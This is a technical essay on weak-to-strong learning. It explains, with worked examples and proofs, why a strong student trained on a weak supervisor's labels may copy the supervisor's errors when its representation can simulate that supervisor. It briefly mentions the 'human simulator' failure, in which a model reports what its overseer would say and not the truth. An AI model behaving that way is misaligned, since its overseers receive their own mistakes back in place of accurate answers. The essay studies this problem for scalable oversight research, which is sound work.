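# Truth Directions and Supervisor-Simulating Directions in Weak-to-Strong Learning

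## What does it mean for a model to encode both the truth and its supervisor's answers?

Weak-to-strong learning trains a machine-learning model on labels from a supervisor less capable than the model itself. The weak supervisor, which may be a person or a small model, answers a set of questions and gets some of them wrong. The strong student, a larger model that has already learned a lot from pretraining on text or images, is then trained on those answers. An experimenter scores the student against the correct answers, which are not used in training. Researchers want to know whether the student outperforms its supervisor, and by how much.

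Interest in the question comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate their outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for any human to check reliably. No such assistant existed at the time, so the group, at OpenAI, let a small language model stand in for the human and a large one for the assistant. They finetuned the small model (trained it further on one task) with correct labels, had it label new examples, and finetuned the large model on those weak labels. For comparison, they also finetuned the large model on correct labels and treated the result as its ceiling on the task.

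The hope behind weak-to-strong learning was that the supervisor would not have to teach the student anything new. A student that can write complicated code presumably also represents whether the code does what the user asked, so the weak labels would only need to elicit that knowledge.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard score for such an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

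PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose a code reviewer judges 80 of 100 programs correctly. A strong model gets 95 right when it trains on the programs' actual test results and 86 right when it trains on the reviewer's verdicts. The student's gain, which is the supervisor's error minus its own, is 6 points. The ceiling allows a gain of at most 15 points, so the PGR is 6/15, or 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a negative value means the student is worse than its supervisor.

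In an image-classification experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for DINO, a much better network that had learned from unlabelled images. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test pictures, the DINO student on 64.2% and the ceiling model on 74.9%, which makes a PGR of 41.5%. A weaker version of DINO reached only 60.7% but had a higher PGR, 57.8%, because its ceiling was just 63.7%. A student with a higher PGR can therefore be less accurate.

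The measure is still in use. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, applied it to three tests, one of which asks whether a given program is correct. On a test of chat preferences, two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and scored no higher than 0.23, while a team of AI agents reached 0.97. That result came from small models, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried the agents' best method on a production model.

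### What a linear head can compute

To see what a student could learn from weak labels, suppose the reviewer approves every program that works and rejects most that don't, but approves broken code when it looks tidy. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) shows a program that such a reviewer might approve. It is meant to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, but its tidy code steps through the odd positions instead. The language model CodeLlama 7B assigns this wrong program a higher probability than a correct one. Let +1 mean "works" or "approve" and −1 mean the opposite, and suppose 100 programs divide as follows.

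| Kind of program | Number | Truth | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 50 | +1 | +1 |
| Broken, looks untidy | 30 | −1 | −1 |
| Broken, looks tidy | 20 | −1 | +1 |

The reviewer is right 80% of the time, and anyone who can recognise tidy but broken code could predict all the mistakes.

When the student reads a program, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, and then into another such list at each successive layer. The list at one chosen layer, often the last, is the representation of that program. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it has 2,560 entries. A linear head turns the representation into an answer by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the results:

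f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w_d h_d(x)

Here x is the program, the h's are the entries of its representation, d is the number of entries and the w's are the weights. Real heads usually also add a constant, which this example omits. Training adjusts only the weights and leaves the representation as it was after pretraining. This is a simplification, since finetuning normally changes the whole network, but Burns and colleagues ran their language experiments both ways and saw qualitatively similar results. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests that the success of the linear version may partly explain why so much of the early theory is about linear heads.

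Each choice of weights gives a different function from programs to answers. The span of the representation is the set of all functions that some choice of weights can produce. A linear head cannot compute a function outside this span, however long training lasts.

Training also needs a measure of disagreement. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses the average squared error, which is the squared difference between two answers to the same question, averaged over all questions. The reviewer differs from the truth by 2 on a fifth of the programs and by nothing on the rest, so the reviewer's error is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. With enough labelled programs, training on the reviewer's verdicts returns the function in the span that has the smallest average squared error against those verdicts. This function is called the projection of the verdicts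 onto the span, and its remaining error against the verdicts is the misfit. Experiments with yes-or-no labels mostly minimise cross-entropy instead, so the squared error is an idealisation, chosen because it turns the problem into geometry.

We can draw the functions as points on a plane, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared error between the two functions. The function that always answers 0 is at the centre, and the truth is one unit to its right. The reviewer is 0.6 units to the right of the centre and 0.8 units up, so its squared distance from the truth is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, as before.

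A student with a very poor representation might have only a single number, which is +1 for working programs and −1 for broken ones. Its head can only scale that number, so the span is the horizontal line through the centre and the truth. The point on this line closest to the reviewer is directly below it, at 0.6. After training, the student outputs 0.6 for every working program and −0.6 for every broken one, tidy or not, and the misfit is 0.8² = 0.64. If a positive output means "approve", the student is right about all 100 programs, including the 20 that fooled the reviewer, because its representation encodes only whether a program works and so can't reproduce the reviewer's mistakes.

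### Two directions in one representation

A more capable student's representation might include a second number, equal to 1 for broken programs that look tidy and 0 for everything else. The weights (1, 0) still output the truth. The weights (1, 2) output the reviewer's verdict, which is +1 for working programs, −1 for untidy broken ones, and −1 + 2 = +1 for tidy broken ones. The span now covers the whole sheet, including the points for the truth and the reviewer's verdict.

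The weights (1, 0) are a truth direction, meaning that a head with these weights outputs the true answer. The weights (1, 2) are a supervisor-simulating direction, meaning that a head with these weights outputs what the weak supervisor would answer, including its errors. They are called directions because a list of weights can be pictured as an arrow in the space of representations. The head's output rises as a representation moves along the arrow.

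The second number only has to detect the kind of code that the reviewer misjudges. It carries no information about the reviewer as a person, and the student could have learned it for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. Subtracting the first set of weights from the second leaves (0, 2), which outputs the reviewer's error on each program. So a representation with a truth direction also has a supervisor-simulating direction if and only if some set of weights outputs the supervisor's errors.

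Real models match these definitions only roughly. The phrase "truth direction" appears in Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which reported evidence that linear representations of truth emerge as language models get larger. These representations may capture only a limited notion of truth, which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data.

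For code, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues looked for a correctness direction in four language models by contrasting the representations of correct and incorrect programs for the same task. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of building such a direction. The simplest method subtracts the average representation of the incorrect programs from that of the correct ones, then scores a new program by how far its representation points along the resulting direction. In the first study, the best accuracy at picking the one correct program out of four ranged from 41% to 63%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Chance is 25%, so the direction does carry information about correctness, but it is far from an exact truth direction.

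*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) found a stronger signal for a slightly different question, whether the program a model is about to write will pass its tests. Given one task the model will pass and one it will fail, a linear head ranks them correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 66% when guessing from prompt length alone.

The other half of the example, that the student can also tell what the reviewer will say, is still an assumption. Burns and colleagues expected it to hold for future models, which will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say. Research on eliciting latent knowledge calls the resulting failure the human simulator.

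### Present, linearly decodable, selected

Saying that a model "encodes" something can mean several things. In the weakest sense, it means that some procedure, however elaborate, could recover the information from the model's representation. A representation that preserved the full text of a program would, in this sense, encode the fact that the program works, even if nothing had yet computed that fact. A powerful enough decoder would be computing the answer itself rather than finding it in the representation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount this old objection to elaborate decoders in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

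Linear decodability is a stronger claim, that the answer can be read from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The usual test is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher trains a linear head on examples with known labels and tests it on held-out examples. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which the result depended on what the probe was trained to predict. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour follows from whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is, but a weighted sum cannot in general combine two facts in that way.

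Something similar probably holds for many ordinary tasks. When Burns and colleagues used only correct labels, linear heads on a fixed representation averaged 72% on a set of language tasks, while full finetuning averaged 82%. The last layer therefore did not represent the best available answer in fully linear form.

Most probing studies also use a weaker standard than the definitions above. A probe in these studies succeeds if its output falls on the right side of a threshold, whereas zero squared error requires the exact value. Suppose the student's two numbers were "works" and "looks tidy", with no number for the combination of broken and tidy. Suppose also that some working programs are tidy and others are not. Thresholding a weighted sum of the two numbers could still give the reviewer's verdict on every program, but no weighted sum, even with a constant added, would equal that verdict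 every time.

Which direction training selects depends on the labels. A probe that succeeds with correct labels shows that a truth direction exists, or nearly exists, but a head trained on the reviewer's verdicts might not find it, because the same span contains many other directions. If the reviewer had labelled only working programs and untidy broken ones, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 2) would fit the labels equally well. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) met this ambiguity in their training data for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Where a model's outputs are correct, a probe that fits the labels may be tracking either the correct answer or what the model will output.

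*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that probes cannot settle whether the model itself relies on the information, since a representation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later part of the model reads. This matters less for weak-to-strong learning than it might seem, because a new head can read leftovers, including any that reveal the reviewer's mistakes, as easily as anything else in the representation.

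Training changes the head's weights only to bring its outputs closer to the reviewer's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are true. The student with one number beat the reviewer because it could not copy the reviewer's mistakes, but the student with two numbers can copy them perfectly, and no other function in its span fits the labels as well as that copy. Burns and colleagues concluded more generally that, with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Yet their DINO student, a linear head on a fixed representation, recovered 41.5% of its gap. Why would a head trained only to match its supervisor do better than that supervisor?

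## Why does a head trained on weak labels gain nothing when it can simulate the supervisor?

In the code example, the one-number student's outputs of +0.6 and −0.6 are each 0.4 away from the truth, so its error is 0.4² = 0.16. The reviewer's error is 0.8, and the misfit between the student's outputs and the reviewer's verdicts is 0.64. Since 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, the student's error is lower than the reviewer's by exactly the misfit. Charikar and colleagues proved that a relation of this kind holds for any supervisor, and their theorem also explains why the student with two numbers gains nothing.

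### The misfit-gain theorem

Let f now stand for the truth, g for the supervisor's answers and s for the function the head computes after training on g. For any function u, write ‖u‖² for the average of u(x)² over all questions x. The supervisor's error is then ‖g − f‖², the student's error is ‖s − f‖² and the misfit is ‖s − g‖². Write ⟨u, v⟩ for the average of u(x)v(x) over all questions, which is 0 when u and v are at right angles in the geometric picture.

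The head chooses from some set V of functions. The theorem assumes that V contains the truth and that training finds the function in V closest to g. It also assumes that V is convex, meaning that V contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The span of a representation is convex, and so is the smaller set that remains if the head's weights may not exceed some total size. Under these assumptions,

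‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − g‖²

so the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

The proof is short. For any function u in V, expanding the square gives

(1) ‖u − g‖² = ‖u − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2⟨u − s, s − g⟩

No function in V is closer to g than s is, so the left side is at least ‖s − g‖². Therefore

(2) ‖u − s‖² + 2⟨u − s, s − g⟩ ≥ 0

Now take a small step from the student towards the truth, u = s + t(f − s), with t between 0 and 1. This u is a weighted average of s and f, so it belongs to V. Putting it into (2) and dividing by t leaves

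t‖f − s‖² + 2⟨f − s, s − g⟩ ≥ 0

As t shrinks to 0, the first term disappears, so ⟨f − s, s − g⟩ cannot be negative. Setting u = f in (1) then gives ‖f − g‖² ≥ ‖f − s‖² + ‖s − g‖², which is the theorem.

Geometrically, the truth, the student and the supervisor form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least a right angle. If V is a whole span, it contains the entire line through s and f, so t can also be negative. The same argument then shows that ⟨f − s, s − g⟩ cannot be positive either, so it is zero and the angle is exactly a right angle. The inequality becomes Pythagoras's theorem, and the supervisor's error equals the student's error plus the misfit.

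Restricting the student's weights can make its gain larger than its misfit. If the one-number student could only use weights of 0.8 or more, training would give it a weight of 0.8. Its error would then be 0.04, its misfit 0.68 and its gain 0.76.

The proof assumes nothing about the supervisor. The answers in g could be biased or even malicious, and the student's squared error would still be no larger than the supervisor's. As Charikar and colleagues point out, if the truth is in V, fitting the labels can only move the answers towards it. But the theorem allows the misfit to be zero, in which case the student need not gain anything, and if V is a span, it gains nothing.

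### The part of the error that the student inherits

For a span, we can work out exactly which of the supervisor's errors the student picks up. Let e = g − f be the supervisor's error on each question. For any function u, let Pu be the closest function to u in the span, and let Qu = u − Pu, which is at right angles to everything in the span. Since e = Pe + Qe, Pythagoras gives ‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖².

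Training returns s = Pg, which is the same as Pf + Pe. The truth is in the span, so Pf is simply f, and

s = f + Pe

The student therefore outputs the truth plus Pe, the part of the supervisor's error that a head can reproduce, so its error is ‖Pe‖². Training could not fit the other part, Qe, so ‖Qe‖² is both the misfit and the gain.

The one-number student inherited very little of the reviewer's error. The multiple of the truth closest to that error is −0.4f, which made the student's answers smaller without changing their sign.

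Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, call Pe the transmitted error and Qe the filtered error, and extend the split to students that learn from several supervisors at once. In every case, the error that matters is what remains of the supervisor's error after the student's training has acted on it, and this can differ completely between two supervisors with the same amount of error.

### Both answers in one representation

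Suppose the representation of each question consists of two numbers, the true answer f(x) and the supervisor's answer g(x). The weights (1, 0) are a truth direction, and the weights (0, 1) are a supervisor-simulating direction. Training on the supervisor's answers fits the weights to g. The weights (0, 1) reproduce g perfectly, and no other weights do unless f and g are multiples of each other. The trained student therefore copies its supervisor, and its misfit, gain and PGR are all zero.

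The truth direction is available throughout, but training on the weak labels penalizes using it. Measured against g, the weights (1, 0) have an error of ‖f − g‖². This is the supervisor's own error, so the worse the supervisor is, the worse the truth fits its labels.

A representation with f and the error e has the same span as one with f and g, so both lead to the same student. The two-number student in the code example is a case of this.

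Adding more questions labelled by the same supervisor doesn't help, because the weights (0, 1) fit those labels too. Adding more features doesn't help either, because the fit is already perfect. The salience of the truth in the representation can matter only when training stops early or penalises large weights. Otherwise, multiplying f(x) by 1,000 changes the weight needed to output the truth but not the span, so the best fit stays the same.

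*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) notes that if the student's set of functions includes the weak model, training returns the weak model. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example of a supervisor that uses two rules: it labels a document positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that sees only which words occur can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on anything else. It then reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. In the paper's experiment, a linear head trained on labels from the same rules was more accurate than the rules when its input came from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents whole sentences.

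The word-counting student probably has no exact truth direction, but it still fails because misfit is zero whenever g is in the span. Having a truth direction as well would not change this.

### A supervisor that is right 90% of the time

A numerical example illustrates the cases between full correction and full imitation. Suppose the true answer is +1 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, and the supervisor is right on 90% of each half. A wrong answer is off by 2, for a squared error of 4, so the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.1 × 4 = 0.40.

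If the span contains only multiples of f, the head can only output cf for some number c. The product of f and g is +1 on 90% of the questions and −1 on 10%, so its average is 0.8, which is the c that best fits g. The student therefore outputs 0.8f, and its error is 0.2² = 0.04. The misfit and the gain are both 0.36. The sign of the student's output is correct on every question.

If the span contains both f and g, the student copies the supervisor. Its error is 0.40 and it is right on 90% of the questions.

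Now suppose that the representation contains f and one other feature r, which averages to zero. The part of g that f does not predict is q = g − 0.8f, and ‖q‖² = 0.36. Remove from r anything that f already predicts, and let ρ be the correlation between the rest of r and q. The best fit to q that uses this feature has a squared size of 0.36ρ². The head adds that to its output, so

student error = 0.04 + 0.36ρ²

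| Correlation ρ | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

The damage grows with the square of the correlation, so a feature that is only loosely related to the supervisor's mistakes does little harm. For example, suppose r equals the true answer on half of the questions that the supervisor gets wrong, and 0 everywhere else. Its correlation with q is about 0.69 in magnitude. The student's error is then 0.21, and the student answers 95% of the questions correctly. It repeats the supervisor's mistakes where r is nonzero and corrects the others.

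A less accurate supervisor can therefore produce a better student. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time, but the only part of its errors that the head can represent is a multiple of f, the student outputs 0.6f and has an error of 0.16. A student that copies the 90% supervisor has an error of 0.40. Choosing between the two supervisors in practice would require some information about the truth.

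### Richer representations and missing truths

Adding features to a representation enlarges its span, which can hurt a student trained on weak labels. Once the truth is in the span, each new feature either leaves the student's error, ‖Pe‖², unchanged or increases it. With correct labels and plenty of data, unneeded features do no harm because the head can give them zero weight. The ideal representation for training on weak labels would contain the truth and as little as possible of the supervisor's error. Charikar and colleagues draw a related conclusion, which they call perhaps counterintuitive, that it may be worth looking for weak models whose labels the strong model fits badly.

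Real representations rarely contain the whole truth, and this changes the calculation. Let A = ‖Qf‖² be the error that remains even when the head trains on correct labels. Li and Cai show that the student's error is then A + ‖Pe‖² and that

gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

Let r be the part of a new feature outside the old span, scaled so that ‖r‖² = 1. Adding the feature now both lowers A by ⟨f, r⟩² and raises ‖Pe‖² by ⟨e, r⟩². It helps if r is more strongly related to the truth than to the supervisor's error, and hurts if the reverse holds. Pretraining on more data presumably adds features of both kinds, so the theorem alone doesn't determine whether a larger model will make a better student.

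The gain can also be negative. A student that would have an error of 0.51 even with correct labels can't match a supervisor whose error is 0.40, whatever kind of mistakes that supervisor makes. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average error, 5. The student's average error is 3 when most of the supervisor's error lies outside the span, and 6 when most of it lies inside.

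Misfit is harder to interpret in this setting. With a perfect supervisor, e is zero and the misfit equals A, so all of it is loss. Charikar and colleagues turned the gain into a loss by having eight-layer networks label data for two-layer ones. Their plot of gain against misfit was the mirror image of the original, with each unit of misfit adding about one unit to the student's squared error. The same thing happened when the eight-layer network was the student and they cut its pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250. The larger network then learned the worse representation, and its disagreements with the supervisor were mostly its own mistakes. A large misfit indicates improvement only if the student represents the truth well, which can't be determined from the weak labels.

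Charikar and colleagues prove a second theorem for the case in which the truth is close to the span but not in it. If A is a small number ε and the head trains on n examples, the original inequality still holds up to extra terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). Without those terms, the supervisor's average error minus the misfit would be an upper limit on the student's error. In experiments with MolBERT, a model pretrained on molecules, and much smaller models as its supervisors, gain followed misfit closely. But on ESOL, a dataset about solubility, the supposed upper limit was negative for four of the eight supervisors. A squared error can't be negative, so the extra terms must have been substantial there.

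### How exact the imitation is

The gain is exactly zero only if training reaches the best possible fit, which requires enough weak labels to determine the weights and no regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small). Burns and colleagues tested heads that could simulate their supervisors by construction and saw no substantial improvement. The heads still agreed with their supervisors less than 100% of the time, probably because the data were finite and training used a light penalty.

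Anything that pulls the student away from the best fit breaks the link between misfit and gain, and can leave the student better or worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai illustrate this with a training procedure that halves every label. If the truth is 1 and the supervisor outputs 2, the student outputs 1, which is exactly right. If the supervisor correctly outputs 1, the student outputs 0.5 and does worse than its supervisor.

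A student can also gain when it has too little data to copy its supervisor, as a worked example in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. Each supervisor is a weighted sum of d input numbers, and the weights vary at random between supervisors with variance B. The student is a much wider network that could copy any of these supervisors, but it sees only γd labelled examples, where γ is less than 1. As the student grows, its average misfit and average gain both fall towards B(1 − γ). Making the student larger therefore ensures a gain in this example but does not maximise it. The formula also implies that the gain shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, when there are nearly enough labels to determine the supervisor's weights.

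### From squared error to cross-entropy

Classifiers usually output probabilities and train on cross-entropy, which punishes confident wrong answers severely. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to this case by replacing squared distance with a Bregman divergence. To construct one, take a curve that bends upwards, draw its tangent at y and measure how far the tangent lies below the curve at x. The curve x² gives the squared difference between x and y. Another curve, the negative entropy, gives the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between two probabilities p and q:

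KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Cross-entropy is this divergence plus a term that depends only on the labels, so minimising one minimises the other. Bregman divergences satisfy a version of Pythagoras's inequality, and with f, g and s now standing for probabilities, the result is

cross-entropy of s against f ≤ cross-entropy of g against f − average KL(s‖g)

As before, the set of available functions must be convex and contain the truth. The student must also minimise KL(s‖g), with its own output first. KL divergence is not symmetric, so this differs from the standard training objective, KL(g‖s), which puts the labels first.

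*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proves the same inequality and explains why its proof fails for the standard order. Like the proof above, it relies on a small step from the student towards the truth. With squared error or the reversed divergence, the term whose sign matters is proportional to the length of the step, so if it isn't negative for a small step, it isn't negative for the whole distance. In the standard order, the term contains a logarithm of the step, and its sign could be different over the whole distance. A proof for the standard order would need a further assumption.

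The inequality also requires the set of heads to be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two heads is also in the set. Classification heads generally don't meet this condition, because each passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead train a weighted average of k heads, which satisfies the inequality up to an error of order 1/√k. They tried this with k = 100 on the experiment in which AlexNet labels pictures for DINO, and the larger DINO model scored higher than the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues had reported.

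They also used GPT-2 to supervise three larger versions of itself on four language datasets. Larger students had larger misfit and lower test loss, so at least in this family, they did not copy their supervisor more closely. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, mainly because the students could not represent the truth exactly. Gain and misfit were closer when the researchers scored every model against the best student trained on correct labels.

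Xu and colleagues prove inequalities for both orders of the divergence without assuming convexity or that the student can represent the truth. To do this, they have to average over randomly varying supervisors and subtract an extra term from the misfit. This term is zero if the student's answers match a suitable average of the supervisors that could have produced that student. Researchers can't normally compute that average, so the result is more useful for explaining when a gain should appear than for predicting a gain for a particular student.

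None of these inequalities guarantees better accuracy. Suppose the student's representation in the code example contains "works", "looks tidy" and a constant, but no separate number for code that is tidy but broken, and half of the working programs are tidy. The truth is in the span and the reviewer's verdict is not, so the theorem for squared error guarantees a lower error. The best fit lowers it from 0.80 to about 0.56, but the student's output is still positive for all 20 tidy broken programs. The student therefore makes the same 20 mistakes as the reviewer, and its accuracy stays at 80%.

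The zero-gain result carries over to cross-entropy more easily than the guarantee does. If some head outputs exactly the supervisor's probabilities, its divergence from the supervisor is zero, and any head with different outputs has a positive divergence. This holds for either order of the divergence's arguments. Training then returns a head that matches the supervisor, whether or not the set of functions is convex or contains the truth.

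With yes-or-no labels, a head can closely copy the reviewer even when the verdict is outside its span. If "works" and "looks tidy" are each coded as 1 or 0, the score works + tidy − ½ is positive for exactly the programs that the reviewer approves. Multiplying this score by a large enough number brings the sigmoid's output as close as we like to the reviewer's verdicts. A head trained by ordinary cross-entropy, with no limit on its weights, will therefore approach a perfect copy of the reviewer.

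## Can the weak labels show which direction is the truth?

Copying the supervisor fits the weak labels best, but a learner doesn't have to choose the best fit. It could use the labels, the representation and any number of unlabelled questions to pick another direction in the span that seems more likely to be the truth. This can only work reliably if the data would differ depending on which direction is the truth.

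### Two truths behind the same labels

Hold the representation and the supervisor's answers g fixed. Take any function e for which g + e and g − e are both in the span, and suppose that one of these two is the truth. The supervisor's squared error is ‖e‖² in either case. For a learner that outputs s, expanding the squares gives

‖s − (g + e)‖² = ‖s − g‖² + ‖e‖² − 2⟨s − g, e⟩

‖s − (g − e)‖² = ‖s − g‖² + ‖e‖² + 2⟨s − g, e⟩

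The last terms cancel in the average, so the learner's average error over the two cases is ‖s − g‖² + ‖e‖². This equals the supervisor's error if the learner copies g, and is larger otherwise. So if a learner beats the supervisor in one case, it does worse than the supervisor in the other, and by a larger margin.

Any learner behaves the same way in both cases because it receives the same data in both. This holds even if the learner is nonlinear, uses random numbers or studies a billion unlabelled questions. Li and Cai state the general principle that adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from the supervisor's error leaves every label unchanged.

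This is consistent with the misfit-gain theorem. If g + e and g − e are both in the span, so is their midpoint g, and the student can simulate the supervisor. Therefore, if g is outside the span, at most one of g + e and g − e can be inside it.

When yes-or-no answers are coded as +1 and −1, we need a different pair of cases, because g + e would be 3 wherever the supervisor wrongly answers +1. In the code example, the first case is that f is the truth and the reviewer wrongly approves 20 programs. The second is that g is the truth and the reviewer is always right. A student that rejects those 20 programs is 20 points more accurate than the reviewer in the first case and 20 points less accurate in the second. The same reasoning works for any f and g, because a student that disagrees with the label is right in one case and wrong in the other where f and g differ, and wrong in both where they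 agree.

Knowing that the reviewer makes mistakes, and even exactly how often, would not show which direction is the truth. The reviewer approves 70 of the 100 programs. Suppose the representation can pick out two separate groups of 20 among those 70, one with tidy code and one with long comments, and exactly one group is broken. The reviewer is right 80% of the time whichever group it is. A student that rejects the tidy group but otherwise agrees with the reviewer is right about all 100 programs if the tidy group is broken, and about only 60 if the other group is.

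A student can still beat its supervisor, and can expect to do so if it has some outside information. If there is a 90% chance that the truth is g − e and a 10% chance that it is g + e, the best output is g − 0.8e, with an expected error of 0.36‖e‖², about a third of the supervisor's. The 90% can't come from the labels, but it might come from experience of how similar reviewers go wrong, or from a known tendency of training to favour some directions over others.

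Discarding the weak labels doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that its label-free algorithm did no better than guessing on a dataset of poems built so that the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm failed because nothing in the poems themselves made this the question to answer. Weak labels at least indicate roughly what the task is.

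*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical case of the same problem. Language models that judge other models' answers tend to prefer long or well-formatted ones. A natural remedy is to fit a Bradley–Terry model with an added bias term for length. The model gives each answer a quality score and predicts the judge's choice between two answers from the difference in their scores, plus the bias term. But increasing the effect of length and lowering the quality scores of long answers to compensate leaves the predictions exactly the same. Across 48 pools of real judges, changing the size of the bias term made no difference to how well the model fitted the data, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

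### What the misfit reveals

Some things can be measured without the truth. For a head that fits the weak labels as well as possible, Li and Cai's formula for the gain is

gain = ‖g − s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩

The first term is the misfit, which anyone can compute from the weak labels and the student's outputs. The second depends on the truth, but it is zero if the truth is in the span, as in the misfit-gain theorem. Someone who knows that the truth is in the span can therefore compute the gain without checking any answers.

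The student's remaining error is another matter. In the code example, the possibilities include these:

| Reviewer | Student's representation | Misfit | Gain | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | One number | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Right 80% of the time | Two numbers | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Always right | Two numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A misfit of zero shows that the student gained nothing, either because the reviewer made no mistakes or because the student reproduced them all. A developer who sees the misfit fall as students get larger faces the same uncertainty. The cross-entropy version of misfit that Mulgund and Pabbaraju use has the same ambiguity.

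Misfit can also mislead someone choosing between supervisors. Suppose the truth is in the span, and one supervisor has an error of 10 inside the span and 11 outside it, while another has 0.1 inside and 1 outside. Training on the first gives a gain of 11 and a student with an error of 10. Training on the second gives a gain of 1 and a student with an error of 0.1. Charikar and colleagues suggest instead choosing the student with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and its misfit. When the truth is in the span, that difference equals the student's error. But computing it requires the supervisor's error against the truth, so the rule needs some correct labels.

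If the truth may lie partly outside the span, even the gain is uncertain. Let M be the misfit, and suppose that a student trained on correct labels would have an error of at most A. Li and Cai's analysis implies that the gain lies between M − 2√(AM) and M + 2√(AM), and unlabelled data can't narrow this range. Training is guaranteed to have helped only if M is greater than 4A.

### Identical data, opposite gains

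Li and Cai construct an example that reaches both ends of this range. Each question has three independent properties, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student represents u and z but not v. There are two supervisors:

g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

The truth direction is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other. The questions, labels and trained students are the same in both worlds.

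Training on the first supervisor's labels removes v, which the student can't represent. In the first world, that supervisor was right about v, so removing it raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25, a gain of −1. In the second world, the supervisor had the sign of v wrong, so removing it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25, a gain of 3. The misfit is 1 in both worlds. For the second supervisor, the gain is 3 in the first world and −1 in the second. Without correct labels, any method of predicting whether the first supervisor's labels help will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

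If we remove v from the truth, leaving ½u or −½u, this ambiguity about the gain disappears, because the truth is then in the span and each supervisor's gain is 1 in both worlds. But we still can't tell from the labels which world we are in, and the best student depends on that. Mixing the two supervisors' labels in the right proportions gives a better student than using either alone, and the best proportions are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other.

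More generally, two separate pieces of information about the truth are missing. Whether training helps depends on how the truth correlates with the residuals g − s, the parts of the labels that the students couldn't fit. Which student is best depends on how the truth correlates with the differences between the students' outputs. The residuals are at right angles to the span and the differences are inside it, so knowing the first correlation doesn't tell us the second, or vice versa. A truth direction and a supervisor-simulating direction both give functions in the span, so choosing between them requires the second correlation, which we can't get by measuring the misfit.

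Additional supervisors help only where their errors differ. Subtracting one supervisor's answers from another's cancels the truth and leaves the difference between their errors, so a mistake they all make goes undetected. For example, if every reviewer approves tidy but broken code, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the mistake. Li and Cai find a condition under which the labels from three or more supervisors determine everything needed to weight the supervisors except a single number. Each supervisor's answers must be a multiple of the truth plus an error that is uncorrelated with the students trained on the other supervisors. But unlabelled data can't confirm that this condition holds.

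### The cost of clean labels

The remaining information has to come from clean labels, which are known to be correct and don't depend on the weak supervisor. Li and Cai assume that the questions with clean labels are chosen at random, and they allow some noise in these labels as long as it averages to zero.

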